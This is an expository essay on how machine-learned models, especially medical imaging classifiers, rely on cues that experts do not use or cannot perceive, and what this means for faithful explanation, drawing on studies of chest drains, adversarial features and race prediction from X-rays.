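# When a machine-learned model uses information that human experts do not, and what this means for explaining its answers

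## The expert's model of a task and the model a machine learns

A machine-learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a person wrote. People now train such models to do experts' work, such as reading X-rays, and judge them mainly by how often their answers are right. This does not show which information a model used. It may rely on something in the data that no expert can perceive, or on something that every expert can see but none would accept as evidence. An explanation in the expert's terms may then be wrong about how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct.

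A radiologist can diagnose a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on a chest X-ray by finding the edge of the lung, a thin line with only dark air beyond it. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) may give the same answer for the same image. But if the patient is already being treated, the image may also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray and often means that somebody has already diagnosed a pneumothorax, so the classifier can get the right answer by detecting the drain.

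*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that seemed to work this way, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When a radiologist went through its errors, many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then compared cases with and without drains by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected the easier group, because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap after training on a different collection,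 with an AUC of 0.85 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The cases without a drain also matter more to a doctor, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

### Rules that people wrote

The radiologist in this story works with a *domain model*. This is the set of variables, vocabulary and causal or rule-like links that experts in a field use to describe a task and justify their answers. For a pneumothorax, the variables include the position of the lung edge and the presence of air outside it, and the vocabulary includes the names for these. One causal link is that escaped air makes the lung collapse, and another is that the diagnosis leads doctors to insert a drain. A rule specifies which signs are enough to report a pneumothorax.

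MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and choose antibiotics, used a domain model made of rules from human experts. Under one rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available, this is evidence for *E. coli* with strength 0.4 and for *Klebsiella* with strength 0.2. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The doctor types WHY instead of answering, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, which connects compromised hosts to suppressed immunity. A second WHY brings up a rule that connects suppressed immunity to steroids, and a third brings up the meningitis rule. MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying these rules, so the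 printout accurately recorded how it worked.

However, the record left out most of the medicine. Another rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this reason. Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave slow and tentative rationalisations. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason at all. The order of its questions, for example, depended partly on the order in which people had entered the rules.

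A domain model is less complete than the name suggests, even within its own domain. A doctor who asked MYCIN "why?" might have wanted to know how the program reached its answer, which the trace showed. They might also have wanted a *justification*, meaning grounds for accepting the answer, which they had to find elsewhere.

### What training leaves open

A *learned model* is the input-output function that training on data has produced, together with its internal representations. In the X-ray case it is a neural network, which turns pixel values into a score through many layers of arithmetic. Training repeatedly compares the score with the label on each image and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The developers choose the images, the labels, the architecture and the measure of error. An ordinary training set does not indicate that the label "pneumothorax" should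 be based on the lung edge rather than the drain.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of gap *underspecification*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a problem underspecified when several features, such as colour and shape, would each give perfect accuracy on the training set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses a looser definition that fits practice better, in which many different settings of the weights do equally well on new data of the same kind and training returns an arbitrary one of them. Two such networks can perform equally well in testing but behave differently once a hospital installs them. The drain is a slightly different case, because neither the drain nor the lung edge predicts the label perfectly, and a network can lower its error further by using both.

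### What an answer rests on

To find out how a trained model uses a cue, someone has to change or remove the cue. The *information an answer rests on* is any information that, if changed or removed while everything else stayed the same, would change the model's answer or its confidence.

Suppose an invented task has two yes-or-no cues. The expert knows only one of them, which is right 80% of the time, while the other is right 90% of the time. A model that copies the unknown cue will still match the expert's cue in 74% of cases if the cues err independently (0.8 × 0.9 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 for both wrong). In those cases, nobody can tell from the answer which cue produced it. Flipping one cue at a time shows which one the model uses, because its answer changes every time the unknown cue is flipped and never when the expert's cue is.

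The AUC figures for the chest drain fall short of this test, because pneumothoraces with drains might just be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifier confidence was higher in images with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, which is harder to explain this way. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did intervene, using an image-generating model to erase the pneumothorax from X-rays and keep the drain. They had to protect the drain with a mask, since the generating model had also learned that the two go together and could erase both. Their classifier still labelled these images as showing a pneumothorax, so its answer on them did not depend on the collapsed lung. The drain is the obvious candidate for the cause, but a direct test would erase the drain and leave the lung alone.

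The same test works on people. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) blurred mammograms to varying degrees and gave the same 720 exams to ten radiologists and five neural networks. For soft tissue lesions, blurring made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest, but it had no effect on the radiologists. The networks had been relying on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. A network may also fail on blurred images simply because they differ from the images it was trained on. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred images, blurring no longer affected how well they separated the soft tissue cases, which suggests that the networks could do without the fine detail.

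### Present, encoded, used

A model can fail to encode information that is present in its input, and it can encode information that has no effect on its answer. Claims about what a model "knows" often don't distinguish between information that is present in the input, encoded by the model, and used to produce the answer.

The networks in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, for example, so the information is present in the pixels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three radiologists on 480 images and found that the model encoded more information about sex, age and race than the radiologists could read from the same images. These findings don't establish whether a disease classifier's answers depend on race. Glocker, Jones and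 colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, treat that as a separate question that has no established method for answering it.

Researchers usually look for encoded information with a *probe*, a small second model trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates a limit of probes with a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the unit with the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can therefore read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, even though changing that unit would not affect the output.

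Trained networks also carry information they do not need. The controlled tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties with high accuracy that the network did not need for its task. To check whether a network uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes deleting it from the network's activity and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between what a probe for truthfulness can read and what one language model uses. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of components. Removing components that the probe weighted heavily and that also affected the model's output flipped the true-or-false answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When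 they chose the components on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, about 12% against 8.5%.

A model can also rely on a piece of information to a greater or lesser degree. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which drain and disease usually appeared together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.226, far worse than guessing, on images where only one was present. They then rescaled the scores separately for images with and without a drain, without changing the network, and the AUC was 0.73 on both sets. Signs of the disease must have been influencing the scores from the start, but less than the drain was.

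### Four kinds of mismatch

Experts are limited to *accessible information*, which is what they can obtain from the material in front of them with their senses, tools and time. The following cases compare the information the model uses with what is accessible to the expert and what the expert would count as relevant.

| Mismatch | Example | Difficulty for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The expert cannot perceive it | Race in a chest X-ray, if a disease classifier uses it | The expert cannot check it against the image |
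| The expert can perceive it but would not count it | A chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax | The expert can check it, and will object |
| Both use it but combine it differently | Blood pressure, "high" to a doctor and a number in a weighted sum to a model | A list of the right inputs still misdescribes the reasoning |
| The expert has it and the model does not | The knowledge that a drain is a treatment | An explanation that cites it describes the expert |

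The table does not show whether the information is reliable. A cue that experts do not use may be a *shortcut*, which predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. It may also be a real sign of disease that the field has not yet discovered. For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits in the breast, Makino and colleagues found that networks used fine detail, some of it outside the areas that radiologists had marked as most suspicious. They could not tell whether this detail was a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

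### Faithful and plausible explanations

An *explanation*, here, is an account of how an output came about. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts it with an interpretation, which is what the output means to the person who has to act on it. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should find a mechanic.

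Learned models are often explained with a *feature attribution*, a score for each part of the input that is meant to show how much that part contributed to the answer. In Broniatowski's example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf, and LIME, a method that produces such scores, picked out the snow in the background. This explanation is *post hoc* because a separate method produced it after the classifier had given its answer.

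An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the model based its answer on, and *plausible* if an expert finds it convincing. If the drain produced the score for the X-ray at the start, "there is a drain in the chest" would be a faithful explanation. "The lung edge is visible, with air beyond it" would be plausible and true of the patient, but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes clear that a correct argument for a conclusion need not be how the model reached it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and attaches similar ones to another model's decisions. The generator is designed to produce plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when somebody acts on it, such as a judge who takes it for the real basis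 of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating these tests as an open problem.

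### Explanations in the domain's own terms

Some researchers ask for more than faithfulness. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, require that an explanation use only terms that have a meaning in the expert's field. They call an explanation that uses foreign terms, such as distances, weights or hidden layers, a *quasi-explanation*, which a data scientist may follow but a doctor will not. A model is *explainable* if it meets the requirement, and *explained* only when an expert accepts it as accurate enough and consistent with knowledge from outside the dataset.

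Even a linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, may not meet this requirement, although many textbooks treat such models as easy to interpret. Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that the sum of blood pressure and temperature is not a medical concept. The coefficients also depend on the units. In one of their examples, an object's weight in kilograms seems to matter more than its length in decimetres, but switching the length to metres reverses the order. They would replace the formula with a set of rules of the form "if the length is between these values and the weight between those", which an expert can read one at a time.

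A rule that infers a pneumothorax from a chest drain meets this vocabulary requirement, because "drain" is an ordinary word in radiology. A radiologist would understand the rule but refuse to accept it, so the model would count as explainable even though the radiologist rejected its reasoning. The requirement also doesn't ensure that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a false account of the classifier in terms of lung edges and escaped air would meet it too.

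Explanation is harder when the field has no word for what the model uses. Kovalerchuk and colleagues exclude terms that have no meaning in the domain *yet*, and they note that discoveries often come before the theory that accounts for them, as Kepler's law of planetary motion did. Suppose a network's answer depends on a texture in breast tissue that radiologists have never named. An explanation in existing terms would be unfaithful, because it would have to either omit the texture or misdescribe it as something familiar. The texture could be given a name, but a radiologist could not learn from the name alone whether the texture has anything to do with cancer.

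## Why training selects information outside the expert's model

A network can learn to use a texture that radiologists have never named, because training adjusts its weights to reduce prediction error, whether or not experts recognise the features involved. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every possible label. The usual measure of error, *log loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. If images with a certain texture are labelled "malignant" more often than other images, weights that respond to the texture reduce the loss, so the program strengthens them, just as it would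 strengthen weights that respond to a tumour's outline. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about photographs of animals, where a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

What a network learns depends on a pattern's predictive value and on how easy the architecture and training procedure make it to learn, so a network can miss a useful cue. Neither factor has a built-in connection with an expert's vocabulary.

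### How much a model can gain

Information theory puts a number on what a model could gain by going beyond the expert. Let *X* be the input, such as all the pixel values of an X-ray, and let *Y* be the correct label. Let *h*(*X*) be whatever the expert extracts from *X*, such as a list of findings. The *mutual information* I(*Y*; *X*) is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then:

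I(*Y*; *h*(*X*)) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

The inequality holds because the expert derives the findings from the image. A summary can lose information about the label, but it cannot add any that the image lacked. The size of the loss is:

I(*Y*; *X* | *h*(*X*)) = I(*Y*; *X*) − I(*Y*; *h*(*X*))

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is how much information the full image adds about the label once all of the expert's findings are known. If it is zero, the findings contain everything in the image that bears on the label, and a model gains nothing by using anything else. If it is above zero, the best possible model that uses the full image has an average log loss (with logarithms to base 2) exactly that much lower than the best possible model that uses only the findings.

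A real network, trained on a limited number of examples, may capture only part of this gain. The inequality also assumes that the expert and the model have the same input. A doctor who has talked to the patient knows things that are not in *X*, and may do better than any model given only the image. The quantities describe the population that the data came from, so a cue that works only in one hospital counts in full if all the data came from that hospital.

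The invented task with two cues shows how this works. The expert's cue, H, is right 80% of the time, and the unknown cue, S, is right 90% of the time. The two classes are equally likely, and the cues err independently within each class. The expert extracts only H from the input, so *h*(*X*) is H.

| Cues available | Information about the class | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.28 bits | 80% |
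| S | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| H and S | 0.64 bits | 90% |

The expert is missing about 0.36 bits, the difference between the last row and the first. Odds show how the best classifier would use both cues. S alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the class it indicates, and H alone gives odds of 4 to 1. When the cues agree, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the class S indicates, or about 69%. The best classifier therefore always gives the answer S indicates and is right 90% of the time. It uses H only to adjust its confidence, so adding H to S increases the information but not the accuracy.

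The cues disagree in 26% of cases. In these cases, the classifier goes against the only cue that the expert knows about, and it is usually right. The expert could tell from the accuracy alone that the classifier uses something besides H, since a classifier that used only H could be right at most 80% of the time. But a score of 80% would not show that a model used only H, because a poorly trained model could get that score by using S badly and H not at all. If S became no better than a coin toss at a new site, the classifier's accuracy would drop to 50% while the expert's stayed at 80%. The classifier would still report 97% confidence whenever the two cues agreed.

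### When the data do not settle which cue to use

This task has a single best classifier because S is the better cue. If a third cue, T, matches S in every example the developers have, a model that follows S and a model that follows T will give the same answers on the training data and on any test data from the same source. They will differ only in cases where S and T differ, and the developers have no such cases. The task is then underspecified, and the developers cannot tell from a model's accuracy which of the two cues it uses.

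D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from *structural* failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use a cue that will later stop working. Networks that all learned to follow S, for instance, would fail in the same way at the new site. When a task is underspecified, two training runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines such things as the network's starting weights, can produce networks that depend on different cues and therefore fail in different ways.

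To look for this, D'Amour and colleagues varied choices such as the random seed in production-grade systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records, then compared the resulting models on *stress tests*. Some tests split the data into subgroups, some used data from a different source, and others changed one thing about an input and checked how the output responded. In every application, the team found models that performed equally well on ordinary test data but differently on the stress tests. An explanation that is faithful to one network may therefore be false of another with the same design, training data and accuracy.

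When underspecification produces several equally accurate models and one of them uses cues that experts accept, developers can choose that model without losing accuracy. They do not have this option when the expert's cue is weaker. In the two-cue task, requiring the model to rely on H would lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The two-cue task includes, by assumption, a strong cue that the expert doesn't know about. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such cues in standard collections of photographs. They started from *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They proposed that the alterations change patterns that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the classifiers.

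"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) defines a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is *useful* if the number correlates with the label, and *robust* if it remains useful after the most damaging small change to the image. Standard training minimises a loss that does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so a classifier will use both.

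To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images, the researchers built a training set in which nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. They took a photograph, of a dog for example, and chose a target class, such as "cat". They then altered the image very slightly so that an already trained classifier answered "cat", and saved it with that label. After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new classifier on the altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They made one version of the training set with randomly chosen target classes and another with a fixed rule, such as assigning "cat" to every dog.

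| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is lower but more informative. In that version, training pictures that look like dogs are labelled "cat", so a classifier that learned from the visible content would label ordinary pictures of dogs "cat". The new classifier could label them correctly only by using information that the tiny alterations had added to the training images labelled "dog".

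Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on such features, nobody can expect an explanation that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that produces human-looking explanations of such a model would hide features the model depends on. The researchers propose building human preferences into training.

### Objections and later tests

The paper drew published replies within months. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also added faint traces of visible features to the images. He trained a simple linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images, using only features he could prove were robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the normal test set, so visible features could account for some of the original result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet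 result; the CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%.) With fixed-rule labels it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule experiment was more reliable, and that non-robust features plausibly accounted for most of its accuracy.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no images have been altered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63.1% of test images, and used it to label the training set. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these errors alone reached 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the second network partly reconstructs the first. Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept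 this description but argue that it supports them. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, the second network can learn that green suggests frogs, and this helps only because it is true of the photographs. Their example also shows that Wallace's experiment is a limited parallel to the original one, because anyone can see a green background, whereas the new labels in the original experiment depended on alterations that people could hardly see.

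Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, reported a result more damaging to the general theory. He made alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task, and these almost never fooled a newly trained network. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new classifier scored under 3% on normal test images, because it had learned to match the images' visible content to the wrong labels. Some adversarial examples therefore involve no useful pattern. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their argument requires only that some adversarial examples depend on useful features.

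Networks can learn from patterns that people don't see, but whether they rely more on these than on visible ones depends on the set-up. Nakkiran's comparison runs used ordinary alterations and a fixed rule for assigning wrong labels. When he limited the total change to each image, the new classifier agreed with the true labels on 33.2% of test images and with the wrong labels on 27.3%. When he instead limited the change to each pixel, it agreed with the true labels on 23.7% and with the wrong labels on 40.4%, so the visible content had the stronger influence.

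Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how general these patterns are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one dataset with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on them by several methods. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels, but only 0.141 when it learned by restoring noisy images. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits what people can learn from them about the objects in the photographs, but the problem remains for users of diagnostic classifiers, which developers usually train on labels.

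*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features by a small amount each, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the feature that matters. On this view, an alteration that makes a network label a dog as a cat is a mixture of interfering signals, and need not resemble anything in real pictures of cats. The new classifier still learns something useful because the interfering signals are themselves useful. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they could test only the second effect,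 using an indirect measure of superposition. They don't claim that superposition is the only cause of adversarial examples.

If they are right, the mislabelling experiment is weaker evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns which people cannot see. But there is other evidence. Engstrom and colleagues welcome a finding from another reply to their paper, that networks can learn to classify images from the high-frequency component alone, the very fine variation between neighbouring pixels that looks meaningless to people. That experiment does not involve adversarial alterations, so superposition does not explain its result.

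Saying that people cannot see the patterns a model uses may also be too strong in some cases. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. For most of the images, people chose the correct label at a rate well above chance. However, they chose from a list of options, which is easier than noticing the pattern unprompted.

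### Whether the gap closes as models improve

Some people expect the mismatch to disappear as models get better. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call this position "automatic convergence" and argue against it. Its supporters note that language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing competent poetry and code, and infer that people and models must now share many more concepts. If that trend continues with larger models and more data, people and models should eventually share all their concepts.

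*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for a possible mechanism: each task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that can do many tasks has few options left. A larger network is, on this account, more likely to be able to reach the best of them. The paper tested 78 image models by listing which pictures each one treated as most similar to a given picture, then comparing the lists. Models that solved more tasks had lists that overlapped more with each other. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the paper also found that better language models matched image models more closely.

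Two papers question this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that the link between performance and similarity holds only for this measure of overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the original result. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises the second paper's objection as a concern that some of the apparent agreement comes from random or spurious correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow.

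Even if the models are converging, they may be converging on something that people do not share. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary adversarial images made for one network led a separately trained network to give the same wrong answer up to 82.5% of the time. The two networks evidently shared a good deal that a human viewer lacked. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors capture different information, which may prevent full convergence. A radiologist's eyes and a file of exact pixel values differ in this way.

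Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons why the gap will remain. First, adversarial examples will probably continue to exist, and people cannot reason about them. They add that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response, and nobody can yet explain why. Second, machines are on course to outperform people, and "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, even if it seemed to narrow while machines were catching up.

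The second argument is sound for a task like the two-cue one, where 90% accuracy is impossible without the unknown cue. It is weaker for other tasks, because a model can also beat experts by weighing the same findings more consistently or by working through more possibilities. An expert might understand either of these without new concepts. Superhuman accuracy therefore shows that the model does something experts do not, but not necessarily that it uses information they lack.

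Direct comparisons with human viewers favour Hewitt and colleagues so far. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with people who played an online game, marking the parts of a photograph that mattered for recognising the object. The players' maps covered almost 200,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network, the team calculated how sensitive the answer was to each pixel, compared the resulting maps with the human ones, and scored the match as a percentage of the agreement between two groups of people. The closest network reached 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match got worse as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, which was right on 85.8% of images, scored 22%. People tended to mark parts of the object, such as an animal's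 face, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar turning point in how well networks predict the recorded responses of neurons in a part of the monkey visual system involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, and got worse after that. One of the few networks to beat human accuracy, released in 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also note earlier studies in which more accurate networks made mistakes more like those of humans. A network's answers can therefore become more human while the evidence behind them becomes less so, which can mislead anyone who infers a model's reasons from its answers.

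One weakness of comparing maps is that pixel sensitivity is a feature attribution, and a noisy map may reflect the method rather than the network. In Linsley and colleagues' version, the network that best matched the human maps had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered images to make a network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues note that such training makes sensitivity maps look more meaningful to people, so part of that network's advantage could come from cleaner maps. The neuron recordings don't depend on these maps, so the agreement between the two kinds of evidence is more persuasive. However, both concern how everyday objects are recognized, and neither involves experts at work.

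Fel and colleagues also showed that a network can become more accurate without matching people less closely. They added a term to the loss that penalises a network when its sensitivity map differs from the human one. Networks trained with this term matched people more closely and classified more accurately than the same designs trained on labels alone. The new loss directly rewards a better match on the maps, but Linsley and colleagues report that the method also improved the prediction of monkey neurons, which were not part of the training. The method required researchers to collect human judgements about what mattered in each image.

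## Information that experts cannot perceive

Fel and colleagues could train networks to rely on the same parts of a photograph as people do because people could mark those parts. Nobody knows which part of a chest X-ray to mark as evidence of the patient's race, yet networks can predict race from these images with an AUC well above 0.9. An expert could miss such a signal for several reasons, which would call for different remedies.

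The signal may be too faint for people to see. A network receives brightness as numbers, so it can distinguish two greys that look identical to people. Software can exaggerate the difference enough for people to see it, but the result may still look like noise.

The data may also contain information that the expert's screen does not show. For example, a program can plot a histogram of how many pixels in an X-ray have each level of brightness. Radiologists normally look only at the image, although they could read the histogram if the software displayed it.

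A signal can also consist of many cues that are too weak to notice individually. Suppose the unknown cue in the two-cue task, which is right 90% of the time, is a majority vote among 163 faint cues. Each is right 55% of the time, and they err independently. A person who studied one faint cue would find it barely better than a coin toss, and nobody can tally 163 of them at a glance, but a network can add them up. Flipping a single faint cue changes the majority in only about 3% of cases, so testing the cues one at a time would make each look almost irrelevant.

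Finally, the signal may be visible to experts who have never learned to recognise it. Eye doctors, for example, have no reason to practise guessing a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and nobody corrects them when they are wrong. Untrained experts perform at chance in this case too, so testing them can't distinguish it from the other cases.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including when the team trained a network on one hospital's chest X-rays and tested it on another's. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists tend to assume the task is almost impossible,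 and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* puts their performance at chance.

Average body build, breast density and rates of some diseases differ between racial groups, so a network might have been using one of these to predict race. To check whether this explained the result, the team then tried to predict race from the recorded values alone, without the images.

| Information used to predict race | AUC | AUC using the images |
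|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | above 0.95 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most | above 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most | above 0.95 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because it is higher on average in Black patients. Bone is the brightest part of an X-ray, so the team capped the brightness of every image at 60% and trained new networks. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. It was also 0.95 for Black patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

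These comparisons are stronger evidence against the recorded variables than against the traits they stand for. An X-ray shows how fat and muscle are distributed, which body-mass index does not record, and how severe a patient's heart failure is, which a disease label leaves out. A network could therefore get much more from body build or disease than these variables capture. Consistent with this, the team's AUC was only 0.75 after training on data in which disease was equally distributed, although a smaller training set might account for some of that drop. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

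### Searching the image for the signal

To find out where the information was in the image, the team also trained networks on filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps coarse structure, such as the outline of the chest, and a high-pass filter keeps fine texture, such as the variation between neighbouring pixels. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were extremely blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images could still predict race after every recognisable structure had gone and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

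Lowering the resolution did not isolate the signal either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels and then fell, but it was still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels. When the lungs were separated from the rest of the image, both parts carried information, with more of it outside the lungs.

Heat maps, a form of feature attribution, highlighted regions of each X-ray. When the team covered these regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The regions evidently mattered, but the network could also use information outside them.

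In another test, the team divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid and trained networks either with one patch blacked out or with only one patch visible. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), the preprint of the same study, gives the individual results. Blacking out any one patch left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that saw only one patch reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a patch from the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 with one from the middle row, 0.75 with a bottom corner, and 0.60 with the patch between the bottom corners.

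These figures do not fit a signal made of independent weak cues spread evenly over the image. The 163 faint cues in the invented example together would give an AUC of about 0.97, but a random ninth of them would give only about 0.73. Since one patch can do nearly as well as eight, the patches must share much of their information. This also explains why covering parts of the image failed to locate the signal. If several regions each contain enough information, the network can do without any one of them.

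Another limit of the filter and patch tests is that the team trained new networks on the altered images, so the results show what information those images contain, but not what the original network used. The tests with added noise and blur used the original network. Its AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur, which could mean that it relied on fine detail or only that the degraded images differed from those it was trained on.

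### How much comes from known confounders

Later studies give more weight to confounders, which are other differences between patients or images that are correlated with race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tried to predict race from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained on 99,909 videos from Stanford had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 there, but only 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on a single view of the heart had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.63 on that hospital's own patients. Sex was much easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.85 when a network trained at Stanford was tested at Cedars-Sinai.

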